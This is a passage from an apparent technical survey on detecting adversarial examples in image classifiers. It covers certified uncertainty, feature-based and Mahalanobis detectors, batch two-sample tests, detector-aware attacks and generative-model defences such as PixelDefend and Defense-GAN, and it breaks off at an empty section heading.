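Meinke and Hein gave the first proof of low confidence over a whole neighbourhood of an input. Their method, CCU (certified certain uncertainty), trains a classifier together with two simple density models, one for the training data and one for miscellaneous other pictures. Each model is a mixture of 100 Gaussians. If p(x | in) and p(x | out) are the two densities and M is the number of classes, the final probability of class y is

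$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x, \text{in})\, p(x \mid \text{in}) + \frac{1}{M}\, p(x \mid \text{out})}{p(x \mid \text{in}) + p(x \mid \text{out})}$$

This assumes that both sources are equally likely beforehand. Suppose there are ten classes and the classifier itself is 99.9% confident. The final confidence is 99% if the model of the training data assigns the input 100 times the density that the model of the other pictures does, 55% if the densities are equal, and 10.9% if the ratio is 1 to 100. During training, Meinke and Hein keep the Gaussians for the other pictures wider than those for the training data. Far from all data, the wider Gaussians always dominate, so the confidence tends to 1/M even if the classifier is a ReLU network.

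A Gaussian's density depends only on the distance to its centre, so it is easy to bound over a ball of inputs. With ten classes, confidence is provably at most 11% if the density ratio stays below about 1 to 89 throughout the ball.

Meinke and Hein then compared CCU with other methods near uniform noise. Around each of 200 noise pictures, they took the largest ball in which CCU's confidence was guaranteed to stay at or below 11% (1.1% for CIFAR-100), and searched it for the input that each detector scored highest. A search succeeded if this input scored higher than the median real picture. For CIFAR-10, all 200 searches succeeded against the ordinary network, ODIN and outlier exposure, and none succeeded against ACET or CCU. Outlier exposure had an AUROC of 0.988 on the original noise and 0 on the inputs that the search found. CCU was certain to pass this test, because Meinke and Hein used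 its own guarantee to choose the balls. But the failures of other methods still show that a good score on random noise is little evidence of how a detector will do on nearby inputs.

CCU did about as well as outlier exposure on photographs from other datasets. For a CIFAR-10 network tested on CIFAR-100, the AUROC was 0.942 for CCU, 0.953 for outlier exposure and 0.873 for the ordinary network. For a CIFAR-100 network tested on CIFAR-10, the three scores were much closer, at 0.802, 0.816 and 0.786 respectively. CCU's bound takes effect far from the training data, so it helps little with photographs that resemble that data.

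## Can a detector built on the classifier's own features catch adversarial inputs?

Softmax confidence barely distinguishes adversarial examples from real pictures, but a detector can also use the activations of the network's hidden layers, known as features. An adversarial example is almost identical to a real picture but produces very different logits, so the activations for the two must diverge somewhere inside the network.

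*Adversarial Examples Detection and Analysis with Layer-wise Autoencoders* (Wójcik, Morawiecki and colleagues, 2020) argues that the features of an original input and its adversarial version move apart gradually, because each layer can stretch small differences and these stretches multiply. If twenty layers each stretched a perturbation by a factor of 1.2, it would end up 38 times as long. In the paper's experiments, FGSM examples already stood out in early layers, while examples from stronger attacks looked normal until the last few.

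### Density and dropout

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, assume that adversarial examples lie off the data manifold. Suppose an attacker alters a picture of a dog so that the network labels it a cat. Feinman and colleagues consider three places where the altered picture may land:

- It may be far from all real cats, in which case an estimate of how densely cats occupy that region should expose it.
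- It may be near the real cats and also near the boundary between dogs and cats, where the network's answer should be unstable.
- It may be near the real cats but far from the boundary, for example in a pocket of the kind that Szegedy and colleagues imagined. This case is the hardest to detect.

They estimate density in the last hidden layer, where they expect the classes to have simpler shapes than in pixel space. Let φ(x) be the features of input x, t the label that the network gives it, and X_t the training pictures of that class. The score is

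$$\hat K(x) = \sum_{x_i \in X_t} \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x_i) \rVert_2^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

where σ, the bandwidth, determines how quickly a training picture's contribution fades with distance. With σ = 1, a training picture at distance 0.5 adds 0.78 to the score and one at distance 3 adds 0.0001.

They measure instability with dropout, a training technique that switches off random units. They keep it on after training, run each input through the network 50 times, and compute the variance of the outputs. If the probability of "cat" is 0.9 in half the runs and 0.1 in the other half, the variance is 0.16. If it is 0.5 in every run, the average is the same but the variance is zero.

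A logistic regression combines the two scores. Feinman and colleagues tested it on a mix of adversarial examples, clean pictures, and pictures with random noise about as large as the adversarial changes. The noisy pictures serve as a control, because almost any small change moves a picture off the manifold. The AUROC was 0.926 on MNIST, 0.902 on SVHN and 0.855 on CIFAR-10. Among the attacks on CIFAR-10, it was lowest for FGSM, at 0.722.

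Which of the two scores works better depends on the attack. Feinman and colleagues ran two versions of the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats small FGSM steps, on CIFAR-10. When the attack stopped as soon as the label changed, the variance rose for 83.4% of the pictures and the density fell for 76.4%. When it continued well past that point, the density fell for 98.8% of the pictures but the variance rose for only 4.0%. A detector based on variance alone would have scored most of these adversarial examples as less suspicious than the originals.

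### Dimension around a point

Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, estimate the local intrinsic dimension at a point from how its neighbours are spaced. They use the formula that Pope and colleagues applied to natural pictures, but divide the sum of the logarithms by the number of neighbours, k, instead of k − 1.

The estimate is high when the neighbours are all at similar distances. Suppose a point on a flat sheet has four neighbours on the sheet, at distances 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, which gives an estimate of 1.7. If we move the point a distance of 1 at right angles to the sheet, every squared distance grows by 1. The distances become 1.03, 1.12, 1.25 and 1.41, and the estimate rises to 5.9.

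Ma and colleagues compare each input with 100 random clean pictures and compute one estimate for each layer of the network, usually from the 20 nearest neighbours. A logistic regression then uses these estimates to decide whether the input is adversarial. On CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 0.989 for an optimisation attack by Carlini and Wagner that looks for a small L2 change, compared with 0.938 for the combination of density and dropout. For FGSM, the AUROCs were 0.824 and 0.704.

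The calculation with the sheet would also apply to random noise in pixel space. But at the softmax output of the CIFAR-10 network, noisy pictures had nearly the same estimates as clean ones, and only adversarial examples had clearly different estimates. This separation appeared in the fully connected layers near the end of the network and was clearest at the softmax output. The detector therefore seems to measure how strongly the network reacts to a change, more than how far the picture is from the manifold of natural pictures.

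A detection score computed from the classifier's own features may depend on which network the attacker used. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, found one such score, local intrinsic dimensionality, ineffective for adversarial examples made with a different network.

### Mahalanobis distance

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, fit a normal distribution to the features of each class. Each class c has its own mean μ_c, but all classes share one covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the features vary around the means. If f is the feature vector of an input, its log-density under class c is, up to a constant,

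$$-\tfrac12 (f-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f-\mu_c) \;=\; -\tfrac12 f^\top \Sigma^{-1} f \;+\; \mu_c^\top \Sigma^{-1} f \;-\; \tfrac12 \mu_c^\top \Sigma^{-1} \mu_c$$

The first term on the right is the same for every class, so it cancels when Bayes' rule turns densities into class probabilities. This leaves a softmax with linear logits, as in the last layer of an ordinary network. For this reason, Lee and colleagues expected a trained network's features to roughly follow such distributions. Because the first term cancels, the class probabilities cannot show that an input is far from every class.

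The detector keeps that term. Its score is

$$M(x) = \max_c \; -(f-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f-\mu_c)$$

The detector's score is minus the squared Mahalanobis distance to the closest class. This distance gives more weight to deviations in directions where the data vary little. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. An input that differs from the class mean by 0.5 in only the first feature has a squared distance of 0.25. An input that differs by 0.5 in only the second has a squared distance of 25, even though both inputs are the same Euclidean distance from the mean.

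Lee and colleagues compute the score at several layers after changing the input slightly to raise the score, with a step much like ODIN's. A logistic regression trained on clean and attacked pictures then weights the layers. The table gives their AUROCs for a ResNet on CIFAR-10. DeepFool is another attack that looks for a small change to the picture. The density detector in the table uses softmax confidence instead of dropout variance.

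| Training examples for the detector | Attack in the test | Density and confidence | Local dimension | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same attack | FGSM | 0.812 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| Same attack | BIM | 0.823 | 0.963 | 0.996 |
| Same attack | DeepFool | 0.811 | 0.885 | 0.916 |
| Same attack | Carlini–Wagner | 0.559 | 0.822 | 0.958 |
| FGSM only | BIM | 0.162 | 0.954 | 0.989 |
| FGSM only | DeepFool | 0.768 | 0.719 | 0.781 |
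| FGSM only | Carlini–Wagner | 0.563 | 0.775 | 0.939 |

The Mahalanobis detector did best in every row, but its AUROC for DeepFool fell from 0.916 to 0.781 when it was trained only on FGSM. The density detector's AUROC of 0.162 for BIM is far below chance, so after training on FGSM it usually rated BIM examples as cleaner than real pictures.

The local-dimension detector's AUROC for the Carlini–Wagner attack on CIFAR-10 is 0.822 here but 0.989 in its developers' experiments, which used a different network. Figures from separate papers are therefore a poor basis for ranking detectors.

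Wójcik and colleagues tested a detector trained without any attacks. They trained autoencoders on the features of several hidden layers, so that a large reconstruction error suggests that the features are unlike those of real pictures. With a DenseNet on CIFAR-10, a version that also trained on the Carlini–Wagner attack had an AUROC of 0.978 for that attack, compared with 0.682 for a version that trained only on clean data. For DeepFool, the figures were 0.914 and 0.653. The clean-data version also used a shorter summary of each layer, which may explain some of the drop.

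### The dimension of gradients

Gradients with respect to the network's weights also depend on the input. *GradID* (Razmjoo, Sharifian and Bagheri Shouraki, December 2025) proposes detecting attacks by the intrinsic dimension of a set of such gradients. The researchers expect adversarial examples to lie in narrow, steep parts of the loss surface, which would confine the gradients to fewer directions. They therefore hypothesize that attacks lower the gradients' dimension. This is compatible with Ma and colleagues' finding that attacks raise the dimension of the activations, since the two quantities are different.

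To test an input, GradID adds the input's gradient to a reference set of gradients from clean images, estimates the dimension of the enlarged set, and flags the input if the estimate is unusually high or low. To save computation, it uses only gradients with respect to the last layer's weights. On CIFAR-10, Razmjoo and colleagues report detecting 96.4% of FGSM examples, 92.7% of DeepFool examples, and all PGD and Carlini–Wagner examples. On the higher-resolution photographs of MS COCO, the rates were 85.4% to 95.3%.

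These rates are less impressive than they look, because the method computes the loss with the input's *true* label. For the last layer, the gradient with respect to the weights of class k is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_k} = \bigl(p_k - \mathbf{1}[k = y]\bigr)\,\phi(x)$$

where p_k is the probability of class k, and the bracketed 1 equals one for the true label y and zero otherwise. If the network gives the true label 99% probability, the factor for that label is only −0.01. If an attack reduces the probability to 1%, the factor is −0.99, so the gradient is about a hundred times larger. The true label therefore makes a successful attack easy to spot, but a deployed detector doesn't have it. Anyone who did could simply compare it with the network's answer.

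Razmjoo and colleagues also set the thresholds at the 10th and 90th percentiles of the values for clean pictures, so the detector should flag about 20% of clean inputs as adversarial.

### How many alarms are real?

Suppose a detector catches 95% of attacks and flags 5% of clean inputs, and one input in a thousand is an attack. A million inputs then contain 1,000 attacks, of which the detector flags 950, and 999,000 clean inputs, of which it flags 49,950. The share of alarms that are real is

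$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.001}{0.95 \times 0.001 + 0.05 \times 0.999} \approx 1.9\%$$

If one input in 1,000 is adversarial, a detector that catches 95% of attacks would need a false positive rate of about 0.095% for half of its alarms to be real. GradID detects 96.4% of FGSM attacks, but with its expected false positive rate of 20%, only about 0.5% of its alarms would be real.

A detector with a high AUROC can still miss most attacks at a low false positive rate, because AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that would flag far too many clean inputs. If the scores of clean and attacked inputs follow normal distributions with the same spread, a detector with an AUROC of 0.98 catches about 43% of attacks at a false positive rate of 0.1%. With one attack per thousand inputs, about 30% of the detector's alarms would be real attacks.

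A detection rate of 95% can also be too low against an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of evading detection, the probability that at least one of twenty attempts succeeds is about 64%.

### Attackers who know about the detector

Ordinary attacks such as FGSM and PGD are designed only to change the classifier's label. If they produce unusual features, that may only be because nothing in the attack penalizes them. An attacker who knows that a detector checks the features has a reason to keep them normal, and good results against FGSM or PGD do not show whether the attacker can do so.

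A detector-aware test treats the classifier and the detector as one system. An attack succeeds only if the input stays within the perturbation budget, is misclassified and passes the detector. The test also has to fix the detector's threshold in advance and report its false positive rate, since a detector that rejects every input, including clean ones, would stop every attack.

Most early detectors became much less effective in such tests. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) compared ten of them and concluded that the properties thought to be intrinsic to adversarial examples are not intrinsic to them.

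Ma and colleagues ran their own detector-aware test on 1,000 images from each dataset. Their attack failed every time against the full detector, and at least 95.7% of the time against a version that used only one layer. But a failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one, because it shows only that one search found nothing. As with gradient masking, the search may have had poor gradients to follow.

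### Is detection easier than classification?

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that anyone with a robust detector for attacks of size ε could build a classifier that is about as robust to attacks of size ε/2. Robust detection is therefore closer in difficulty to robust classification than it seems, even though a detector only has to flag an input, not label it correctly.

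The proof starts from a classifier and detector that already work well together. They accept a clean picture and label it correctly. For any other picture within ε of it, they either raise an alarm or still give the right label. Now suppose that an attacker has moved a clean picture x₀ by at most ε/2, to x. We can recover the correct label as follows:

1. Search all the pictures within ε/2 of x for one that the detector accepts.
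2. The search must succeed, because x₀ is among these pictures and the detector accepts it.
3. Whichever accepted picture x′ the search finds, it is at most ε/2 from x, and x is at most ε/2 from x₀. By the triangle inequality, x′ is at most ε from x₀.
4. The detector accepted x′, so the classifier's label for x′ must be correct. We give x the same label.

The distance halves because the perturbation and the search each take up half of the total distance allowed. A detector that worked at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 would therefore give a classifier that is robust at 4/255.

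This classifier would be too slow to use in practice. Each of the 3,072 numbers in an 8-bit image can take up to nine values within an L∞ distance of 4/255, so the classifier would have to search up to about 10²⁹³¹ images. Tramèr's result does not account for computing time, so it does not rule out a fast detector, even if no fast robust classifier exists.

The classifier built by the reduction needs no more training examples than the detector did. Tramèr uses this to check whether published results are plausible. For 12 of the 14 detectors he examined, the claimed results would imply classifiers far more robust than any known at the time. The detection rates were more likely overestimated. Such classifiers might exist, since people can read slightly altered pictures without trouble, but it would be surprising if researchers had found a way to learn them from ordinary training sets 12 times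 without noticing.

The reduction also works in the other direction, without halving the distance. Given a robust classifier, we can run it alongside an ordinary one and raise an alarm whenever their labels differ. This catches any attack within the budget that fools the ordinary classifier but not the robust one. It also raises false alarms on clean pictures where the two disagree. For two CIFAR-10 networks with clean accuracies of 94.78% and 93.68%, this could be up to 11.5% of clean pictures.

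In theoretical work, mitigation means giving the right answer despite an attack. Gluch and Goldwasser compared it with detection in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (2025). The amount of computation matters to this comparison because Tramèr's method for turning detection into mitigation requires so much of it.

### Testing inputs in batches

Tramèr's result applies to detectors that classify one input at a time. A service that receives many inputs can solve an easier problem, which is to test whether a batch of recent inputs looks like a sample of clean data. This is called a two-sample test. The defender keeps a reference set X of clean inputs, collects a batch Y of new ones, and computes a statistic T(X, Y) that grows as the two sets become less alike.

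A permutation test provides the threshold. The defender pools X and Y, shuffles them, splits them into two new sets of the original sizes, and computes T again, repeating this R times. If Y is clean, the division into "reference" and "new" inputs is arbitrary, so the real value of T should look like one of the shuffled values. The test raises an alarm at level α if

$$\frac{1 + \#\{\text{shuffles with } T \text{ at least as large as the real value}\}}{R + 1} \le \alpha$$

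With 199 shuffles and α = 0.05, the test raises an alarm if at most nine shuffled values are at least as large as the real one. If the clean inputs all come from the same distribution, the probability of a false alarm is at most 5%, whatever statistic the defender chooses. Single-input detectors usually have no such guarantee.

Earlier batch tests mostly used the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For two sets of inputs, X and Y, its square is the average similarity between two inputs from X, plus the average between two from Y, minus twice the average between one from X and one from Y. If the averages within X and within Y are both 0.5, the squared MMD is 0 when the average between the sets is also 0.5, and 0.4 when it is 0.3. With a suitable measure of similarity and enough data, MMD can detect any difference between two distributions, but it is weak on small batches.

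In June 2026, Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, proposed two other statistics, both computed from the classifier's last hidden layer. The first compares how widely the features spread in each set. For a set Z and a similarity function ℓ that equals 1 for identical features, the spread is

$$V(Z) = 1 - \text{average of } \ell(f(z), f(z')) \text{ over pairs of different inputs in } Z$$

and the statistic is the squared difference between V(X) and V(Y). If two clean inputs have an average similarity of 0.3 and two attacked ones 0.1, the spreads are 0.7 and 0.9, and the statistic is 0.04.

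The second statistic measures instability. Zhou and colleagues add Gaussian noise to each input several times and record how its features vary together. They compare these patterns between the two sets because they expect adversarial examples to be less stable under noise. USAD combines the two statistics, giving less weight to information they share.

They tested USAD on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with PGD at 4/255 and a false-alarm level of 5%. With batches of just ten inputs, all adversarial, USAD detected every batch. An MMD test on the same kind of features detected 29.2%, and the best MMD variant in the comparison detected 75.2%. They also ran detector-aware attacks against USAD and against each statistic alone:

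| Test | Ordinary PGD, 10 inputs | Detector-aware, 10 inputs | Detector-aware, 20 inputs | Detector-aware, 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread alone | 100% | 18.6% | 32.6% | 61.4% |
| Instability alone | 48.6% | 38.8% | 71.4% | 91.4% |
| USAD | 100% | 81.8% | 99.8% | 100% |

In the ordinary test, spread alone looks perfect and instability alone looks mediocre, but instability works better than spread against an attacker who knows the detector. USAD, which combines the two signals, keeps most of its detection power against such an attacker, probably because suppressing both at once is harder. But Zhou and colleagues designed these attacks themselves, and someone else might find a stronger one.

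Mixing in clean inputs also weakens the test. With ordinary PGD and batches of 50, USAD detected 90.0% of the batches that were 40% adversarial, but only 35.0% of those that were 20% adversarial. Spread alone detected 99.8% and 77.8% of the same batches, so the statistic best at finding a few attacks in a batch is also the easiest to evade. If one input in a thousand is an attack, about 95% of batches of 50 contain none, and nearly all the rest contain one. Batch tests are therefore better suited to a concentrated attack, such as a burst of altered pictures from one account.

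An alarm means only that the batch differs from the reference set. A new camera or a change of season could also trigger one, so the reference set has to represent the clean inputs the service receives. Zhou and colleagues found that the two statistics still clearly separated adversarial batches from clean ones in one example of a harmless shift. The permutation test doesn't distinguish harmless shifts from attacks, and its guarantee doesn't cover clean inputs that have drifted away from the reference set. Frequent testing also produces many false alarms, up to 72 a day on average for a service that tests one clean batch a minute at the 5% level.

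An alarm also does not identify which inputs were altered. Zhou and colleagues show how to rank the inputs in a batch by their contribution to the statistic, but the guarantee on false alarms applies only to the batch as a whole. They also suggest passing a flagged batch to a single-input detector, but the difficulty that Tramèr described would apply again there.

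## Can a generative model of the data catch them?

The detectors in the previous section used features that a classifier had learned for telling classes apart. A generative model learns what the inputs themselves look like. The case for using one as a detector has four steps:

1. A classifier's probabilities depend only on ratios between class densities, so it can be confident about an input that is improbable under every class.
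2. A density model keeps the densities themselves, so it can show that such an input is unlike the training data.
3. Adversarial examples leave the region where natural inputs lie.
4. They should therefore get unusually low densities, and a threshold on the density should catch them.

The first two steps follow from Bayes' rule, as in the earlier example of cats and dogs. The third is less certain, because small random changes also move a picture off the data manifold. The fourth requires the model to give accurate densities where it had no training data.

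*Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?* (Li, Bradshaw and Sharma, 2019) gives a version of the argument that does not need the third step. Suppose an attacker changes a picture of a cat so that a network labels it "dog". Even if the result is a perfectly normal picture, it still shows a cat, so a perfect model of dogs would give it a low density unless it were truly ambiguous.

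### An early counterexample

Goodfellow and colleagues had already tested generative training in 2014. If networks fail because they learn only to separate classes, training them to model the data might make them robust, or at least confident only on real inputs. They chose a multi-prediction deep Boltzmann machine (MP-DBM), which learns to predict any missing part of a digit or its label from the rest. It labels digits well without a separate classifier, and an attacker can compute its gradients. Other generative models of the time lacked one of these properties.

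The MP-DBM misclassified 0.88% of clean MNIST digits and 97.5% of adversarial ones with ε = 0.25, which is worse than the 89.4% for the maxout network, which had no generative training. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that being generative is not enough to make a model resist adversarial examples, though some other form of generative training might help.

The result is less informative about detection because Goodfellow and colleagues reported only the model's labels. The model may have given the altered digits very low densities even as it mislabelled them.

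### Ranking a picture by its density

Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, tested whether densities reveal attacks. They used a PixelCNN, a network that models a picture one colour value at a time, row by row. For each value, it computes the probability of all 256 possible levels given the values before it. The probability of the whole picture is the product

$$p(X) = \prod_i p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

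This number is tiny for every picture, so researchers usually report *bits per dimension*, which is −log₂ p(X) divided by the number of colour values. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, so if its bits per dimension rise by 0.1, its probability falls by a factor of about 10⁹².

Changes that people cannot see can therefore greatly alter a PixelCNN's score for a picture. Suppose its prediction for each value is a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 8 levels, and an attacker moves every value by 8 levels. If we ignore the effect on later predictions, each value takes 0.72 more bits to encode on average, or about 2,200 more bits for the whole picture. Many tiny effects add up, as in the linear explanation of adversarial examples, but here their sum helps reveal the attack. However, moving each value up or down at random by the same amount gives the same result, so the score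 does not depend on whether the change harms the classifier.

Song and colleagues turn the density into a p-value by ranking the new picture among the N training pictures:

$$p\text{-value} = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{training pictures with density} \le p(X)\}}{N + 1}$$

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures. If 499 of them have a density no higher than the new picture's, the p-value is 0.01. A detector that flags every p-value up to 0.05 should flag about 5% of clean pictures, if the PixelCNN assigns new clean pictures densities similar to those of its training pictures. If it had memorised its training data, clean test pictures would get low p-values too. Song and colleagues found that the p-values of test pictures were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be.

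They then attacked a ResNet with a budget of 8/255, using attacks that did not take the PixelCNN into account. All the attacks lowered the density that the PixelCNN assigned to the images. Detection worked best for FGSM and BIM, and less well for DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which look for smaller changes. Random noise also led to low densities, although it reduced the network's accuracy only from 92% to 87%, compared with 15% under FGSM.

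So this detector responds to disturbance in general, harmful or not. That may be acceptable for a service that receives only clean, uniform pictures, but grainy photographs would trigger it too. Song and colleagues also found it relatively easy to detect changes that lower the density but not changes that raise it, which matters because some inputs from outside the data distribution get higher densities than real ones.

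### Repairing pictures

Song and colleagues also used the PixelCNN to repair pictures before classification, which they call purification. The ideal repair would be the most probable picture within a set distance of the input, but finding it is intractable, and a standard gradient-based optimiser usually made the pictures less probable. PixelDefend instead goes through the colour values in order and replaces each one with the most probable value within the set distance, given the values it has already chosen. With a limit of 16, a value of 130 can become anything from 114 to 146.

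On CIFAR-10, purification raised an ordinary ResNet's accuracy under the strongest attack tried at 8/255 from 0% to 46%, but lowered its accuracy on clean images from 92% to 85%. A variant that leaves some pictures unchanged, combined with training on FGSM examples, reached 70% under attack, compared with 32% for the best competing defence. Song and colleagues chose the variant's threshold with the possible attacks in mind, so that version was no longer independent of the attack.

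They also tried to attack the purifier and classifier together, but the gradients vanished and the attack returned the original pictures. They took this as evidence that such attacks are hard to find, but gradient masking would also produce this result. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) later reduced the accuracy of an ordinary network with PixelDefend to 9%, and found that adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained network made it no more robust. These experiments tested purification, not the p-value as a detector.

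### What the model cannot reproduce

A generative model can also detect adversarial examples without computing a density. If it can reproduce natural pictures but not unnatural ones, a large reconstruction error suggests that the input is unnatural. MagNet, a defence from 2017, has a detector that rejects suspect inputs and a "reformer" that moves the rest closer to clean data. Wiyatno and colleagues note that PixelDefend works on much the same principle but uses one model for both jobs.

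Defense-GAN (2018) uses a generative adversarial network, or GAN, which consists of two networks. The generator turns a random code z into a picture G(z), and the discriminator estimates the probability D(x) that a picture x is real and not the generator's work. Given an input x, Defense-GAN searches for the code whose picture is closest to it,

$$z^* = \arg\min_z \lVert G(z) - x \rVert_2^2$$

and gives G(z\*) to the classifier instead of x. The remaining distance can also serve as a detection score.

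Detecting adversarial examples by their reconstruction error only works if the model reproduces clean pictures very accurately. The CIFAR-10 autoencoder of Shamir and colleagues had an average reconstruction error of 7.88, while an adversarial change was about 0.30 long. If such a change is at right angles to the existing error and the reconstruction stays the same, the error grows only to √(7.88² + 0.30²) ≈ 7.886. On MNIST, where the two figures were 2.1 and 1.01, the error grows from 2.1 to 2.33, which is much easier to detect.

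Wang, Miller and Kesidis (2022), in *Anomaly Detection of Adversarial Examples using Class-conditional Generative Adversarial Networks*, found the same contrast in practice. Their generator takes a class label as well as a code, and their discriminator also estimates the probability p_D(c | x) of each class. If the classifier under attack gives the label ĉ, the two main detection scores are

$$S_g = \min_z \lVert x - G(z \mid \hat c) \rVert_2^2, \qquad S_d = \log D(x) + \log p_D(\hat c \mid x)$$

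When an attacker has altered an image of a 6 so that the classifier labels it a 7, the generator has to imitate that image with a 7. The image still looks like a 6, so the imitation should be poor. The discriminator should also give the label "7" a low probability.

Wang and colleagues measured the area under the ROC curve, which plots detection rate against false positive rate, for false positive rates below 20%. Dividing this area by its maximum gives the average detection rate over that range, which would be 10% for random guessing. The classifier mislabels the Carlini–Wagner examples in the table with more than 90% confidence.

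| Detector | MNIST, Carlini–Wagner | CIFAR-10, Carlini–Wagner | CIFAR-10, FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator's reconstruction error | 76% | 9% | 10% |
| Discriminator | 96% | 94% | 91% |
| An earlier GAN method without class labels | 49% | 29% | 28% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 93% | 52% | 89% |

On CIFAR-10, reconstruction error detected adversarial examples no better than chance, because the generator could not accurately reproduce even clean images. The discriminator did much better and takes only one forward pass, whereas searching for a code takes about 300 steps on MNIST.

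It is less clear that the discriminator succeeded because it models the data. Half of its score, p_D(ĉ | x), comes from what is effectively a second classifier, and the attacks targeted only the first. When Wang and colleagues used the discriminator to relabel the attacked CIFAR-10 pictures it had caught, it labelled about 83% of them correctly. Most of those attacks had therefore not transferred to it, so disagreement between the two classifiers could explain much of the detection. Wang and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the detector. These attackers could always defeat it if allowed a large enough change, but they needed a larger change than they would to fool the classifier alone.

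Santhanam and Grnarova (2018), in *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Leveraging an Entire GAN*, used an ordinary discriminator without class labels, which scored attacked pictures lower than real ones on all four of their datasets. They plot the score distributions but do not give detection rates, so the overlap between clean and attacked pictures is hard to judge. They suggest the average score of attacked pictures as a threshold, but if the scores are spread symmetrically, about half of the attacks would go undetected. In a two-dimensional example, the discriminator also gave high scores to areas without data, because nothing in training had lowered its output there.

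They also used the discriminator to improve Defense-GAN's search, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(z) = \frac{1}{2\sigma^2} \lVert G(z) - x \rVert_2^2 - \log D(G(z))$$

The first term keeps the new picture close to the input, the second keeps it realistic, and σ sets the balance between them. On MNIST, cleaning raised accuracy from 2% to 81% under PGD but only from 2% to 15% under BIM, a closely related attack. For one attack on clothing pictures, it lowered accuracy from 50% to 34%. Because the results vary this much between similar attacks, they are a poor guide to how the method would do against a new one.

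Reconstruction error has also proved fragile in a different task, recognising AI-generated images. In April 2026, researchers reported that attacks cut the accuracy of detectors that use it to nearly zero.

### Bridges between the classes

Even if a generator makes excellent pictures, the set of all pictures it can produce may have the wrong shape. Suppose its codes come from a single bell-shaped cloud, and one code produces a 1 while another produces an 8. The straight line between the codes stays inside the cloud. A continuous generator turns that line into an unbroken series of pictures from the 1 to the 8, and some of them must be neither digit. The model therefore connects two groups of pictures that are separate in the real data.

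Jang, Jha and Jha (2019), in *On the Need for Topology-Aware Generative Models for Manifold-Based Defenses*, proved a general version of this. If the classes are far enough apart compared with the noise in the data, there is a threshold λ such that the region where the data density is above λ contains all the classes but never joins two of them. If the codes come from a mixture of fewer Gaussians than there are classes, a continuous generator cannot produce a region with the right number of separate pieces, however long it trains. At some points the generator's density is at least λ while the true density is below λ.

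For a defence like Defense-GAN, this means that the closest picture the generator can produce may lie on a bridge, where it belongs to no class. Jang and colleagues demonstrated the problem with curves in a plane, such as two interlocking half-moons. They moved points off the curves by 0.2 and then projected them back with a generative model. The table shows the average distance between the result and the original point:

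| Data | Model that ignores classes | Model with one cloud per class |
|---|---|---|
| Half-moons | 0.647 | 0.148 |
| Spirals | 1.523 | 0.443 |
| Circles | 0.699 | 0.180 |

With the model that ignores classes, the projection typically left the point further from its original position than the attack had. Some searches ended on a bridge, and others started near the wrong curve and never left it. The second kind of failure comes from the search rather than the model's shape.

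These are toy data, and nobody knows how many separate pieces the manifold of natural photographs has. One cloud per class may be too few if a class has several pieces. But the theorem gives a reason to prefer models that treat each class separately, as Wang and colleagues' generator does.

### Classifying with the densities

In all these designs, the generative model stands beside a conventional classifier, and an attacker may find inputs on which the two fail differently. A generative classifier uses the same densities to label an input and to decide whether to reject it. Li and colleagues built such classifiers from variational autoencoders. These networks describe a picture x with a short random code z, and the probability of x with label y is an integral over all possible codes. The classifier estimates it from K = 10 codes that an encoder q proposes:

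$$\log p(x, y) \approx \log \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{p(x, z_k, y)}{q(z_k \mid x, y)}$$

It computes this for every label and applies the softmax function, so its logits have a definite meaning as logarithms of densities.

The detector can then reject an input for any of three reasons:

- **Unlike all the data:** −log p(x) is too high.
- **Unlike its class:** −log p(x, y) is too high for the label y that the classifier chose.
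- **Unusual probabilities:** the label probabilities differ too much from their average for that class, for example because the input is ambiguous.

The threshold is the average of −log p(x, y) over the training data plus a multiple of the standard deviation. If the average for real 4s is 100, the standard deviation is 10, and the multiple is 2, the detector rejects any input classified as a 4 that scores above 120.

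Li and colleagues tested four generative designs on MNIST. All of them misclassified fewer than 2% of clean digits, but under PGD with ε = 0.3 their accuracy fell to 2.3%, 4.0%, 7.4% and 29.7%. An adversarially trained network keeps about 92% at the same budget. The best of the four, which passes all information about the class through the code, had an accuracy of 31% under plain PGD for budgets up to 0.3, but 5% when the attack used momentum. Li and colleagues argue that gradient masking is unlikely, since attacks that do not use the classifier's own gradients did much worse than PGD. However, the drop with momentum shows that plain PGD had not found the worst inputs.

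The generative classifiers did better than comparable discriminative ones, and many of the attacks on them could be detected. The detector, with its threshold set to reject 5% of clean digits, caught attacks on MNIST once ε reached 0.3. Some Carlini–Wagner examples were digits that people would also find ambiguous, so it is doubtful whether misclassifying them counts as a mistake. An attack that targeted the classifier and the detector together evaded detection more often but fooled the classifier less often.

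Schott and co-workers developed a similar classifier for MNIST, called analysis by synthesis, at about the same time. It has a separate model for each digit and measures how well each one can recreate the picture. According to Li and colleagues, this takes thousands of random codes and tens of optimisation steps for every combination of picture and label, which makes the method hard to apply to larger problems.

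### Why photographs are harder

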